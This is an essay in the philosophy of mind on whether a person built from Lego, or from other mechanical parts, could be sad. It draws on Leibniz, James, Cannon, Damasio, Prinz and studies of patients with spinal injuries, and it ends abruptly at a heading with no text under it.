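# Could a person built from Lego be sad? Bodies, functions and the attribution of emotion

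## What does it mean to ask whether a Lego person could be sad?

The Lego person is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about whether a human being built from toy bricks, or from gears, rods and other mechanical parts, could be sad. The answer depends on whether emotion is a matter of what a creature is made of, how its parts fit together, what computations those parts carry out, or the body it has to maintain. Philosophers who discuss such cases usually use pain as their example. Sadness is more complicated because it involves a view of what has happened in the world and a change in the body as well as a feeling.

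The scenario has no single source, and writers have used different versions of it for different purposes. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, imagined people running as software on a computer made of mechanically linked Lego blocks. The philosopher Joshua Rasmussen uses a "Blue Lego Argument", summarised by the blogger Chad (2026), against the view that a person is merely a physical brain. Clifford Pickover, another computer scientist, wrote on the website Edge about Tinkertoys, a construction set of rods and spools. Pickover reasoned that if consciousness results from patterns of neurons, then moving assemblies of Tinkertoys could replicate thoughts, emotions and memories. The assemblies would have to be very big, but people have already made computers out of 10,000 Tinkertoys. Pickover readily accepted that Tinkertoy minds could dream and even pray.

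### The Lego brain and the mill

The fullest treatment of the Lego version is Gordon Hawkes's 2017 essay on the blog A Philosopher's Take, which opens with the question "How many Lego bricks would it take to build a conscious, rational mind?" Hawkes put the question to physicalists, who hold that the mind consists entirely of physical parts, none of which is conscious on its own. For a physicalist, bricks and brain cells are the same subatomic particles in different arrangements. Suppose someone builds a scale model of every particle in a brain out of Lego. The model of a single atom might be as large as a planet or a solar system, and the whole brain perhaps as large as the universe. If the real brain is conscious because of how its parts are arranged, physicalists should be able to say which features of the arrangement make it conscious. Until they can, Hawkes argued, they cannot rule out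 a conscious Lego brain.

The essay's second argument starts from Hawkes's view that consciousness is either on or off. If so, anyone assembling a brain one particle at a time must reach a particle that switches consciousness on, and it is hard to see how one more particle could do that.

Some of the objections readers raised in the comments are good. One reader, who signed as Angra Mainyu, pointed out that nobody can build a magnet or a working circuit out of Lego bricks either, because plastic lacks the relevant properties, so a physicalist has ordinary grounds for doubting that bricks could make a mind. Hawkes agreed, and added from an earlier draft that an Earth-sized Lego electron would have to circle its nucleus at a physically impossible speed, and that bricks in a tub do not attract and repel one another as particles do. The same reader answered the second argument, about sudden change,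 with the example of a microwave oven, which is either emitting microwaves or not. None of its parts emits them alone, yet nobody finds this mysterious, so a sudden change does not show that arrangement cannot explain it. These objections leave intact an intuition that conscious and unconscious things differ in kind, which Hawkes openly said the bricks were there to draw out, but the essay does not discuss sadness.

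The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an older version of the same intuition in *Monadology*, begun in 1714 and published posthumously in 1720. He asked readers to imagine a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside they would find only parts working on one another, "and never anything by which to explain a perception". He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and never to a machine.

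Scholars disagree about how the argument works, and some doubt that it is an argument at all. In *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, Duncan finds two different arguments in Leibniz's writings. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz defined perception as the representation of many things in something simple. By that definition, mills and brains cannot perceive because they have parts, but a materialist will just reject the definition. In the *New Essays*, his reply to John Locke, Leibniz argued that thought does not arise naturally from matter because nobody can conceive of sizes, shapes and motions combining to produce something that thinks. Duncan reads the mill passage in the *Monadology* as this second kind of argument. Its weak point is the inference that something cannot happen because nobody can explain how it would.

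In both earlier texts Leibniz discussed a watch alongside the mill. A visitor to a giant watch would also see only wheels, but could work out from them why the hands go round. Leibniz thought that no inspection, however sharp the visitor's eyes, could explain a perception in this way. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes had been more willing to liken people to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) recounts that he asked what the heart is but a spring, and what the joints are but so many wheels.

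### Four Lego people

"A person made of Lego" can mean at least four different things, so two people with different ones in mind will be answering different questions.

*The figure* is an ordinary Lego toy with a sad face and no working parts, so nothing happens inside it when its owner leaves the room.

*The calculating machine* is a vast assembly of mechanical bricks that computes what a sad person's brain computes. It has no body to maintain, so it doesn't need to keep its temperature steady or refill a store of energy. Lanier's blocks and Pickover's Tinkertoys come closest to this case.

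*The self-maintaining body* is a moving Lego robot that senses its own internal condition, such as the charge in its battery or the heat of its motors, and must keep that condition within limits or break down. Physiologists call this kind of sensing interoception. The robot's controller may be far simpler than a brain.

*The functional copy* is a Lego person made by replacing each of a person's neurons and organs with a part that has the same causes and effects. When bad news would make the original person's heart beat faster, a pump in the copy speeds up, and the copy's brain registers the change just as the original's would. Mainyu's point about magnets suggests that nobody could make this copy from real bricks, but the case is still useful because it holds everything fixed except the material.

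Of the four cases, only the functional copy has both the brain's computation and a body with something at stake. The calculating machine has only the computation, the self-maintaining body has something at stake but nothing like the brain's computation, and the figure has neither. Hawkes's universe-sized brain fits none of the four well. It reproduces the shapes and positions of particles but, as Hawkes granted, not their behaviour, so it is closer to the figure than to the functional copy.

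### What sadness consists of

Suppose a child's best friend has moved to another town. The event is the loss of the friend, and the child's appraisal is her evaluation of that loss as mattering to her. A classmate who hardly knew the friend hears the same news and goes back to his lunch. The child's body changes too. She moves slowly, her shoulders drop, and she cries. Her thoughts keep returning to the friend, and she stays in her room or goes to a parent for comfort. All of this also feels a certain way to her.

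The list follows a standard one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear into an evaluation, a physiological change, a feeling, an expression, a tendency to behave in a certain way and a shift of attention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists much the same components for disgust at spoiled food in a fridge. In that scheme, fear ascribes danger to whatever it is about, just as sadness ascribes loss.

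Sadness is harder to link to action than fear or disgust. Fear goes with flight and disgust with pushing away, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that sadness and grief tend to make people less inclined to act. Theorists who define emotions by their motives have replied that sadness does have a very general goal, which is not to relate to the world. That goal fits the child who stays in her room but poorly fits the child who goes looking for her mother, and an account of sadness has to explain both.

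The philosopher Jesse Prinz gave the name "problem of parts" to the question of which of these components an emotion must have, and theorists have answered it in many ways. In the Lego cases, a theorist who thinks bodily change is essential will deny that the calculating machine can be sad, however well it computes, because it has no shoulders to drop and no heart to slow, but this is no reason to deny it if the right appraisal is enough for an emotion.

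From here on, *emotion* means the whole state, made up of its cause, the bodily change and the urge to act. *Feeling* means what it is like to be in that state. Both terms refer to an episode, something that happens to the child on a particular afternoon, rather than a standing disposition like that of a person who fears dogs but has not met one all week.

### Having it, feeling it and seeming to have it

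"Could it be sad?" combines three questions. One is whether the Lego person has the emotion. Another is whether it feels the emotion, which is a question about phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the being to be in it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines phenomenal consciousness by example. The sting of a pinch is phenomenally conscious, and so is a vivid memory of anger, fear or sadness. The early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina is not, and neither is a person's knowledge that pomegranates are red while they are thinking about something else.

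It is controversial whether something could be sad without feeling sad. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, explains that feeling theorists identify joy with the feeling of joy and anger with the feeling of anger, so on their view there could be no unfelt sadness. Cognitivists instead identify an emotion with a judgement or evaluation. Ordinary speakers seem readier than many experts to distinguish having a state from feeling it, at least for pain. Reuter and Justin Sytsma told participants about a soldier who sustains a serious injury, carries on normally and denies feeling any pain until the battle is over. Asked to choose, 70.2% said that the soldier had pain during the battle but did not feel it, and the rest said that he had no pain. Later work found that such answers depend a good deal on context. The result is evidence about how people use the word "pain", and it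 leaves open whether unfelt pains exist. Still, it shows that "it is sad but does not feel sad" need not strike everyone as a contradiction.

The remaining question concerns attributions, which are observers' judgements, right or wrong, about whether something has a mental state. A child who says the figure is sad because of its face has made an attribution, and so has Hawkes, who wrote that a Lego android which behaved just like a human would only be a clever mimic. Researchers can measure how often people make such judgements, and what prompts them, without knowing whether the judgements are correct.

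### What a Lego clock shares with other clocks

Arguments about the Lego person also tend to switch between its material, physical structure, computation and function. A pendulum clock shows how these differ.

The clock's material is brass, or plastic if someone builds it from Lego. Its physical structure is its parts, their arrangement and how they act on one another. A falling weight drives the gears, and the swinging pendulum lets them advance one tooth at a time. A brass clock and a Lego clock can have nearly the same structure in different materials.

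The clock's computation is the rule that takes it from its current state and input to its next state and output, and one can write that rule down without mentioning any material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism gives the general form: if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>. If the clock counts sixty ticks to the minute, starting from 0, then a tick in state 59 returns it to state 0 and moves the minute hand forward. A digital watch can follow this rule without a pendulum or gears. *Can robots have human feelings?* (Sprevak 2006) makes the same point about computers, which people could build from clockwork as well as from silicon, provided the organisation is right.

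Finally, the clock's function is its job in the household, keeping pace with the day so that people can meet at noon. A sundial does this too, without counting anything. But function can be described coarsely or finely. The sundial matches the clock only in its overall job, whereas the functional copy matches a human being neuron by neuron and organ by organ.

In a loose sense of "computation", almost anything computes. Schwitzgebel's example is a falling acorn, which can be described as subtracting one from the acorns on the tree and adding one to those on the ground. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses the word more strictly, for systems whose function is to manipulate certain variables according to rules that depend only on which settings the variables can take (0 or 1, say), not on what they are physically made of. The calculating machine computes in this stricter sense, using brick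 levers that are up or down in place of voltages that are high or low.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causes and effects, not its material, make it the kind of state it is. In the encyclopedia's deliberately simple example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, and anxiety. It also tends to cause wincing or moaning if no stronger desire interferes. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that these causes and effects are computational.

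Multiple realizability is the claim that the same mental state can occur in systems made of very different materials, just as a clock can keep time with brass gears or a silicon chip. Philosophers have illustrated it with octopuses, whose nervous systems differ greatly from human ones, and with imaginary Martians who have silicon in place of neurons. The claim does not specify which materials would work, so plastic bricks may or may not be among them.

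## Is sadness the perception of a change in one's body?

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the American psychologist William James proposed that perceiving an event directly causes changes in the body, and that the feeling of those changes as they happen is the emotion. On his account, when the child hears that her friend has moved away, she feels sad because she cries, although most people would say that the sadness comes first. If James was right, a Lego person with no body to change could not be sad.

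The bodily changes James had in mind include not only tears but also changes in breathing, the width of the blood vessels, the activity of the glands and the tension of the muscles. He noted that in depression the muscles that bend the body tend to prevail over those that straighten it. He thought that, with so many parts involved, every shade of emotion might have its own bodily pattern. He also held that people feel each change, sharply or dimly, the moment it occurs. In 1885 the Danish physiologist Carl Lange published a narrower version of the theory, which traced emotion to the blood vessels alone, and the idea still appears in textbooks as the James-Lange theory.

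### Taking the body away in imagination

James's central argument is that if we imagine a strong emotion and then take away every feeling of its bodily symptoms, only a "cold and neutral state of intellectual perception" remains. Grief without its tears, sobs and pang in the breast-bone, he wrote, would be "a feelingless cognition that certain circumstances are deplorable, and nothing more".

This is an appeal to introspection, and he admitted that some people who tried it reported a different result. Díaz has since put a version of the question to survey participants. Even if everyone agreed with him, the subtraction would show only that felt sadness needs bodily feelings, not that it consists of them, just as a cake needs flour but isn't made only of flour.

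W. L. Worcester, an early critic of James, in effect reversed James's subtraction by keeping the bodily movement and removing what the emotion is about. Sobbing is a spasm of the breathing muscles much like hiccups, but hiccups do not make anyone sad, and shivering from cold does not frighten anyone. In *The Physical Basis of Emotion*, James (1894) replied that these are fragments of the full bodily response and lack the changes in the internal organs, which he thought mattered most. He said that when the whole response occurs without an outside cause, the person does have the emotion, as a dread or grief about nothing in particular. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always say that a person with the symptoms and no emotion is missing some hidden part of the response.

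Worcester also pointed out that a bear in a cage may arouse only curiosity, so the sight of a bear cannot be what makes people run. James answered that people react to the whole situation, including what it suggests to them, and not to the object alone. That seems right, and it explains why the classmate hears the same news as the child and goes back to his lunch. It also means that something has to distinguish losses from other events before the body responds, and this would be true of a Lego body that could droop.

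A cognitivist, who identifies sadness with appraising something as a loss, can accept every step of James's subtraction and say that the "feelingless cognition" left at the end is still sadness, without its feeling. James conceded in 1894 that he had taken for granted that "emotion" meant the felt excitement, and that the dispute had become almost verbal. His argument is therefore about feeling, as the word is used here, and does not settle whether a being could have the rest of the emotion without a body.

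He also limited the conclusion to human beings. He said that *we* cannot conceive of emotion without bodily feeling, but not that a bodiless emotion was a contradiction or that "pure spirits" must lead cold intellectual lives. So the subtraction gives a reason to doubt that the calculating machine would feel sad in the way people do, but it can't show that the machine would feel nothing.

### Cannon's cats and the adrenaline injections

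The best-known attack came from the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon, a former student of James. *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions* (Cannon, 1927) set out five objections, mainly about the internal organs.

Cannon's first evidence came from surgery on animals. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and the vagus nerves of dogs, which disconnected the brain from the heart, lungs, stomach and other organs. One especially emotional dog went on showing anger, joy, disgust and fear as plainly as before. Cannon and his colleagues removed the whole sympathetic division of the nervous system from cats, the part that speeds the heart and raises the hair during excitement. When a dog barked at them, the cats still hissed, growled, bared their teeth and lifted a paw to strike, and the only sign missing was raised hair.

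The psychologist James Angell and the philosopher Ralph Perry replied that this behaviour does not show whether the animals felt anything, and Cannon conceded the point. Another problem with the objection is that, in William James's account, the growling comes before the feeling, so cutting the route back from the organs should not stop the growling. The experiments count against anyone who thinks both that feeling drives the behaviour and that the organs supply the feeling, but James held only the second view.

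Cannon also argued that the internal organs are too insensitive and too slow to produce emotional feelings. Surgeons could cut, crush or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort. People often react emotionally to a picture within 0.8 seconds, but the smooth muscle of the organs can take that long just to start contracting, sweat glands take about three seconds, and the glands of the stomach take about six minutes. This delay is a serious problem for explaining a flash of fear, but much less of one for explaining sadness, which may last all afternoon, long enough for even the stomach glands to respond.

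Another objection was that the organs respond in much the same way in very different states. A racing heart, raised blood sugar and the release of adrenaline occur in both fear and rage, and most of the same changes occur in fever, cold and suffocation. Cannon argued that if emotions were perceptions of these changes, rage and fever should feel alike. Angell answered that the differences might lie in the skeletal muscles.

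Researchers have spent decades looking for bodily patterns that distinguish emotions. Friedman (2010), in *Feelings and the body*, reviews this work and sides with James. In 1953 Albert Ax staged situations that made people angry or afraid, and found different bodily patterns in the two. In a later study, measurements of the heart, circulation and breathing distinguished happy, sad, serene and agitated responses to music. But *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues failed to confirm a distinct pattern for each emotion. *Interoceptive attention and mood in daily life* finds limited evidence that particular bodily states match particular emotions one to one, although bodily activation and reported emotion reliably go together. These findings are compatible, because a statistical method can separate the responses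 to sad and happy music in one experiment even if no bodily signature is common to all sadness. If there is no such signature, sensing one's body cannot by itself make a state sadness rather than, say, tiredness.

The objection that bears most directly on Lego people concerns artificially produced bodily changes. The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón injected a large number of people with adrenaline. They noticed throbbing arteries, a tight throat and trembling, but many calmly compared their state to an emotion, saying "I feel as if afraid" or "as if I were going to weep without knowing why". A smaller number developed a real emotion, usually sorrow, with tears and sobs. Some of them did so only when Marañón had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents before the injection.

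Cannon took the results to show that bodily changes merely support an emotion that is already there, but they fit equally well with the idea that sadness needs both the bodily change and the loss. An experiment on mice also suggests that both the body and the circumstances matter. *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state* describes a light-driven pacemaker that could raise the heart rate of freely moving mice to as much as 900 beats per minute. The faster heartbeat increased anxiety-like behaviour, but only in risky surroundings. Suppressing activity in the posterior insula, a brain region that receives signals from the heart, reduced the effect. The body evidently contributed to the behaviour, which Cannon would not have expected.

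Cannon's own theory was that emotional quality comes from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The neurologist Henry Head had described patients with damage on one side of this region who felt pinpricks, warmth and even hymns far more intensely on one side of the body. Cannon pointed out that the heart and stomach cannot react on one side only, so the extra feeling had to come from the brain. This is perhaps his best evidence, but it shows only that the brain can amplify a feeling without extra input from the organs, not that the feeling would occur if the organs had never supplied any input.

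### Damasio's two loops

The neurologist Antonio Damasio kept the link between emotion and the body but proposed that the brain can temporarily do without the body. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, began with patients who had damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence, language and memory were normal, but they made ruinous decisions about money, work and friends, and they showed and felt little emotion where one would expect it. He proposed that this part of the brain stores links between kinds of situation and the bodily states that accompanied them in the past.

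Suppose that a year after losing her friend the child hears that another friend may be leaving. The process would run roughly as follows.

1. The news brings back what she knows about such situations, in the form of images: an empty seat in class, a phone that doesn't ring.
2. The stored link connects this kind of situation with the bodily state she was in last time, and activates structures such as the amygdala, which organise emotional responses.
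3. By the *body loop*, her body then actually changes, and nerves relay the changes to the somatosensory cortices, the areas of the brain that map the body. By the *as-if body loop*, the signals go straight to those areas, which adopt the pattern they would have had if her body had changed.
4. The pattern appears alongside the images and marks the prospect as bad. If she attends to the pattern, it can become a feeling. If not, it may still influence what she does.

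Damasio believes that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that people may now use the as-if loop more often. Sympathy is one of his examples. In the Scientific American interview *Feeling Our Emotions*, he explained that when people feel for someone who is ill, they recreate that person's pain to some degree, but only in the brain's maps.

This seems to allow that the calculating machine could be sad, since it computes whatever a sad person's brain computes, including the as-if loop, and the body need not change at the time of the feeling. But it is unclear what the loop would simulate in a machine that has never had a body. Damasio and Carvalho (2013), in *The nature of feelings*, hold that feelings require neural maps of body states. A map of a town is still a map of that town after the town burns down, because its lines once corresponded to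 real streets. By the same reasoning, a machine that copied the brain of a particular sad woman might inherit a map of her body, even though it has no body of its own. The case for a body map would be weaker in a machine assembled from scratch, because its patterns would never have corresponded to any body.

It is also easy to write a program that contains both a body loop and an as-if loop. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* describes one, by Bosse and colleagues, in which a stimulus leads to an internal representation, then to preparation of the body, and then to a "feeling" by either route. The body in such a program is just another set of states, so the two loops differ only in which states come between the preparation and the "feeling". If the theory required nothing more than this, its reference to a body would add nothing.

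Critics object to the as-if loop for opposite reasons. *Brain in a vat or body in a world* (2012) presents an enactive view, on which consciousness requires a living body and brain events alone are never enough, so the loop produces feeling only because a living body surrounds it the whole time. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues instead that once a brain has worked out that something is good or bad, it would be inefficient and noisy to produce a bodily response, measure it, and only then act. If the as-if loop avoids this problem by using only the brain's body-mapping areas, emotional responses should depend on those areas, which researchers could test in patients with damage to them.

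On Damasio's theory, the as-if body loop allows someone to feel sad without a bodily change at that moment. It does not follow that something that has never had a body could feel sad, and the feeling machines Damasio later proposed with Kingson Man have bodies to regulate.

### How a bodily perception can be about a loss

Sadness is usually about something. A child might be sad that her friend has gone, but a tight throat or heavy limbs don't seem to be about a friend. Jesse Prinz tried to solve this problem in *Gut Reactions* (2004) by arguing that sadness *registers* a bodily change and, by doing so, *represents* a loss.

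The distinction rests on a theory of how one thing can represent another. Roughly, a state represents whatever evolution, learning or design gave it the job of detecting. The sensor in a smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, but people install alarms to detect fires, so the beep means fire even when burnt toast sets it off, which is why we call that a false alarm. Similarly, a person's perception of her slowed and heavy body responds to the body, but it has the job of detecting losses. Prinz calls such perceptions *embodied appraisals*. The child needs no separate judgement that she has lost something important, because her perception of her body already represents the loss. Prinz also adds a negative marker, a sort of inner signal for "less of this", to explain why sadness is unpleasant.

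Prinz's theory accounts well for some awkward cases. Sadness caused by an illness and not by any event is a false alarm, because it represents a loss that hasn't happened. The theory also allows for sadness without feeling, because Prinz thinks that people can perceive bodily changes unconsciously.

Prinz's account still has a problem with bodily patterns. If sadness and exhaustion produce the same bodily state, it is unclear how perceiving that state could represent a loss. Prinz answers that what triggers the pattern also matters. The same pattern can have different meanings when different sets of stored thoughts and images have the function of triggering it. This is plausible, but it shifts part of the explanation from the body to whatever recognises the loss. Marañón's results suggest the same, since some of his patients felt a real emotion only when the injection followed a talk about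 people they had lost or feared for.

### The right change in plastic

Prinz's account of sadness requires an internal state that reliably follows losses, a way of sensing that state, and a history of learning or design that gives the sensing its function. It doesn't mention a heart, which leaves open whether a Lego robot could meet these conditions.

In a Lego person, the obvious places to look for bodily changes are the battery and motors. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) compares a low battery to hunger and hot motors to the discomfort of overheating. Lim and Yalçin note that a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery is low, yet people do not readily suppose that it feels bad. They suggest routing such signals through an artificial insula, a central hub that classes bodily states as good or bad and links them with outside events. They doubt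 that a ready-made table of bad states and matching behaviours would be enough for feeling, and think a robot would come closer by learning the links over time through interacting with people.

Even a robot that felt its low battery would be hungry, not sad, because batteries run down with use whether or not the robot has lost anything. Suppose instead that a robot can reach its charger only when a second robot lowers a ramp. The two have worked together for months, and the first has learned to rely on the second. One day the second robot is gone. The first searches for a while, then cuts the power to its motors to save charge. The motors cool and the pressure in its pump falls. The robot senses these changes, which follow a loss and are part of how it keeps itself running. If its learning has given this sensing the function of detecting such losses, it is hard to see what condition Prinz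 could add to exclude this robot.

If the robot's motors and pump were replaced with a small lamp in its chest that lights up when the second robot is missing, and a sensor that detects the light, the robot would sense an internal state that reliably follows the loss. But this does not seem to be the relevant kind of bodily change, because the light only signals the loss and has no other effect on the robot. The child's slowed movements and heavy limbs alter what she is able and ready to do, and would do so even if nobody, including her, took them as a sign of anything. So it is too generous to count any sensed internal state that reliably follows loss, though requiring a heartbeat would be too strict. A better requirement is that the loss changes the condition that the body has to regulate, and that the system regulating it senses the change.

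Sensing one changing quantity would probably not be enough for sadness. James thought that an emotion gets its particular character from many bodily changes at once, and a robot that sensed only its pump pressure could not distinguish the effect of a loss from that of a leak. Even if the robot sensed a rich pattern of changes, its feeling, if it had one, might be nothing like the child's. People who want to reserve the word "sadness" for the human feeling could refuse to apply it to the robot for that reason, but they would then have to refuse to apply it to any animal whose body responds to loss differently from ours.

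### Sadness between bodies

The theories so far place an emotion inside one creature, but in *Living with Robots* (2017) the philosopher Paul Dumouchel and his co-author Luisa Damiano place it between creatures. They describe emotions as "interactive, distributed phenomena, in which two or more interacting agents participate". One person's anger may meet with fear, shame, anger or laughter in another. On their view, none of these responses is mistaken, because the other person is not first trying to identify a hidden inner state. The two people are adjusting to each other, and the emotion is that coordination. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether a robot has real emotions behind its expressions, and what matters is whether it responds suitably to its partners' emotional expressions.

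People have emotions when they are alone, which is an obvious problem for the view that emotions exist only in interaction. In a review of *Living with Robots*, DeLancey gives the example of someone far from other people who is sad to learn that a beloved tree has fallen. DeLancey also describes two men, each alone and unaware of being watched. An observer sees that one is angry and the other happy, and decides how to approach each of them. If emotions existed only in interaction, the observer would have no emotion to see before approaching them.

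A defender could reply that solitary sadness is a habit people learn in company, and that the child who goes to her mother for comfort is trying to restore the coordination she has lost. This is surely partly right, but it explains only where sadness comes from and what it is for. The theory must also explain the state of the person mourning the tree, who is sad now, with nobody to coordinate with.

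DeLancey also objects to a passage in which Dumouchel and Damiano compare life with emotional robots to a child's relationship with a stuffed toy. If emotion is only a relation, and a toy can be part of that relation, then a toy can share an emotion as a dog can. That conclusion is hard to accept, and a stricter version of the theory would avoid it by requiring both partners to respond.

### The four Lego people

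None of these writers discussed Lego people, so the entries below are what their theories imply for each case. "Sad" here means having the emotion.

| Theory | The figure | The calculating machine | The self-maintaining body | The functional copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | Not sad | Not sad in the human way, as it has no body to feel | Sad only if losses change its body and it feels the changes | Sad if it feels its bodily changes |
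| Cannon | Not sad | Possibly sad, if the brain's processes are enough | Probably not sad, as its controller is too simple | Sad if its brain adds the emotional quality |
| Damasio | Not sad | Uncertain, as it can simulate a body but has none | Sad only if it links losses with mapped states of its body | Sad |
| Prinz | Not sad | Doubtful, unless simulated bodily changes count | Sad if sensing its body has the job of detecting losses | Sad |
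| Dumouchel and Damiano | Not sad, if both partners must respond | Sad only if it can interact with others | Sad when it coordinates with a partner | Sad when it coordinates with a partner |

The theories disagree most about the calculating machine. Cannon's theory does not rule it out merely for lacking a body, because it holds that bodily changes only accompany emotion. But Cannon was writing about living brains and never claimed that a mechanical one would be enough. The self-maintaining body is the opposite case. It has a body, but most existing robots of this kind would not qualify as sad because they have nothing that recognises a loss, and a better battery sensor would not change that.

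The functional copy has a good claim to be sad on every theory, because its pump, its brain and its dealings with other people all work as the original's did. If it turned out to feel nothing, Prinz could still call it sad, because he allows unconscious emotions. But James holds that the feeling is the emotion, so on his view a copy that registered the change in its pump without feeling it would not be sad.

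## Does sadness fade when the body's signals are cut or replaced?

James held that feeling sad is feeling one's body change. If he was right, people whose brains receive fewer signals from their bodies should feel less sad. Researchers have tested this in people with spinal injuries, a rare nerve disease or an artificial heart pump. Unlike Cannon's cats, most of these people can describe how they feel.

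How to interpret a result depends on what the body is supposed to contribute to sadness. Bodily signals might be a *cause* of the feeling. The child's tears and heavy limbs would then deepen a sadness that would have come anyway, and losing the signals should weaken it but not end it. The signals might instead be *part* of the feeling, as James thought, so that whatever remained without them would not be sadness. Or people might need a body only to *learn* to feel sad. Someone who goes blind at forty can still picture a red door, and someone who loses contact with her body at forty might likewise still feel sad, even if a being that had never had a body could not.

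### Veterans with spinal injuries

The spinal cord carries signals between the brain and most of the body, and a higher injury disconnects more of the body. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 male veterans, five at each of five levels of injury from the neck to the base of the spine. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one since, and to compare the feelings rather than the thoughts that went with them.

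Fear had weakened in 18 of the men and anger in 20, most of all in those with high injuries. One man with a neck injury had dropped a cigarette in bed where he couldn't reach it. He eventually put it out and found it funny that he had not felt afraid. Another still yelled and cursed at injustice because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he called it "a mental kind of anger". Hohmann suspected that the animals in Sherrington's and Cannon's experiments had similarly acted out emotions without feeling them.

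Sadness did not follow this pattern. When Hohmann asked about grief, 11 men could not make the comparison, five reported no change, five a decrease and four an increase. Many of them described their reaction to the injury as grief so overwhelming that nothing earlier in their lives compared with it. Hohmann treated this as an obstacle to the comparison, but it is also evidence that people can grieve after spinal cord damage. Of the 25 men, 23 also said they had become more sentimental. They wept more easily, or got a lump in the throat, at goodbyes, in church and at touching films.

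A follower of James can reasonably reply that a spinal injury leaves much of the bodily side of sadness in place, because the nerves that produce tears and tighten the throat run from the brain without passing through the spinal cord. The injury does more damage to the bodily side of fear, such as the hollow feeling in the stomach that one of the men no longer had before exams. Spinal injury is therefore a better test of James's theory for fear than for sadness.

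Hohmann's method also had problems. The men were comparing their present feelings with memories from up to 17 years earlier, and there was no comparison group of uninjured men who had also grown older. Several of the injured men thought they had simply matured. Hohmann already expected to find a decrease, and he did the interviews himself. He did so because an earlier interviewer, McKelligott, had found few changes, and some of the same men later admitted giving McKelligott false answers so as not to seem odd. But men who wanted to seem normal to McKelligott may also have wanted to agree with Hohmann, whom they regarded as one of their own.

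Later studies have mostly contradicted him, including one by Chwalisz and colleagues in 1988. Fasotti, Schuerman and colleagues asked patients at a Dutch rehabilitation institute about their overall emotional excitability, and the patients thought it had increased since their injury. In *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion* (2002), Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues avoided relying on old memories by showing pleasant and unpleasant pictures to 19 people with spinal injuries and 19 uninjured people matched for sex, age and education. The two groups rated the pictures as equally pleasant and equally arousing, and the injured group showed no decrease in emotional experience.

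This design is better than Hohmann's, but looking at a photograph is very different from losing a friend. The patients' hearts also slowed more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones, as the other group's did. *Evidence toward the potential absence of relationship between temporal and spatial heartbeats* explains that signals from the organs reach the brain through the vagus nerve as well as the spinal cord. A spinal injury does not cut the vagus, so these patients had a bodily response to the pictures and at least one route by which the brain could register it.

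At least one recent result is consistent with Hohmann's. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own responses to frightening and angry scenes. Fear and anger were the two emotions that had weakened in Hohmann's veterans. Still, Reisenzein and Stephan (2014), in *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, point out that most of the strongest studies, which induce emotions in the laboratory and compare patients with matched controls, have found no significant difference in what people feel.

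### When the organs stop responding

Pure autonomic failure is a degenerative disease of the nerves that regulate the heart, blood vessels and other organs. It usually begins in middle age. Patients' heart rate and blood pressure hardly change during exercise or difficult mental arithmetic, so the brain has little bodily arousal to register. The disease is a more direct test of James's theory than a spinal injury, because it removes the bodily response itself.

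*Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (Critchley, Mathias and Dolan, 2001) compared brain scans of such patients with those of healthy people. The patients' activity differed in part of the brainstem whatever they were doing, and in the cingulate and medial parietal cortices depending on the situation. The missing feedback was associated with only subtle impairments in their emotional responses. If feelings were perceptions of changes in the heart and blood vessels, we would expect the patients to have lost much more.

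Three years later, Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, gave patients a set of psychological tests. The patients did as well as healthy people at recognising facial expressions, working out what others were thinking and making decisions in a gambling game. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which the researchers thought might be more sensitive to a person's own feelings. The deficit was not specific to any one emotion, and the researchers said it needed further validation. But it makes the study harder to cite against James, because most of the tests the patients passed measure skills rather than feelings, and none measured how sad a patient becomes after a loss.

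Heims and colleagues suggested that people who fall ill late in life may be protected by responses they have already established, perhaps with the help of "as if" representations in the brain, like those in Damasio's theory. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett offers a related explanation in *Pure Autonomic Failure*, a note to one of her books. She says the brain constantly predicts the condition of the body and uses incoming signals to correct the predictions. In these patients, the brain keeps predicting without receiving the correcting signals, so their feelings probably rest mainly on uncorrected predictions.

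Both proposals fit the idea that people need a body to learn to have feelings. However, Barrett's explanation is hard to test on these patients alone, because one can attribute normal feelings to the predictions and dulled feelings to the missing signals.

### The locked-in majority

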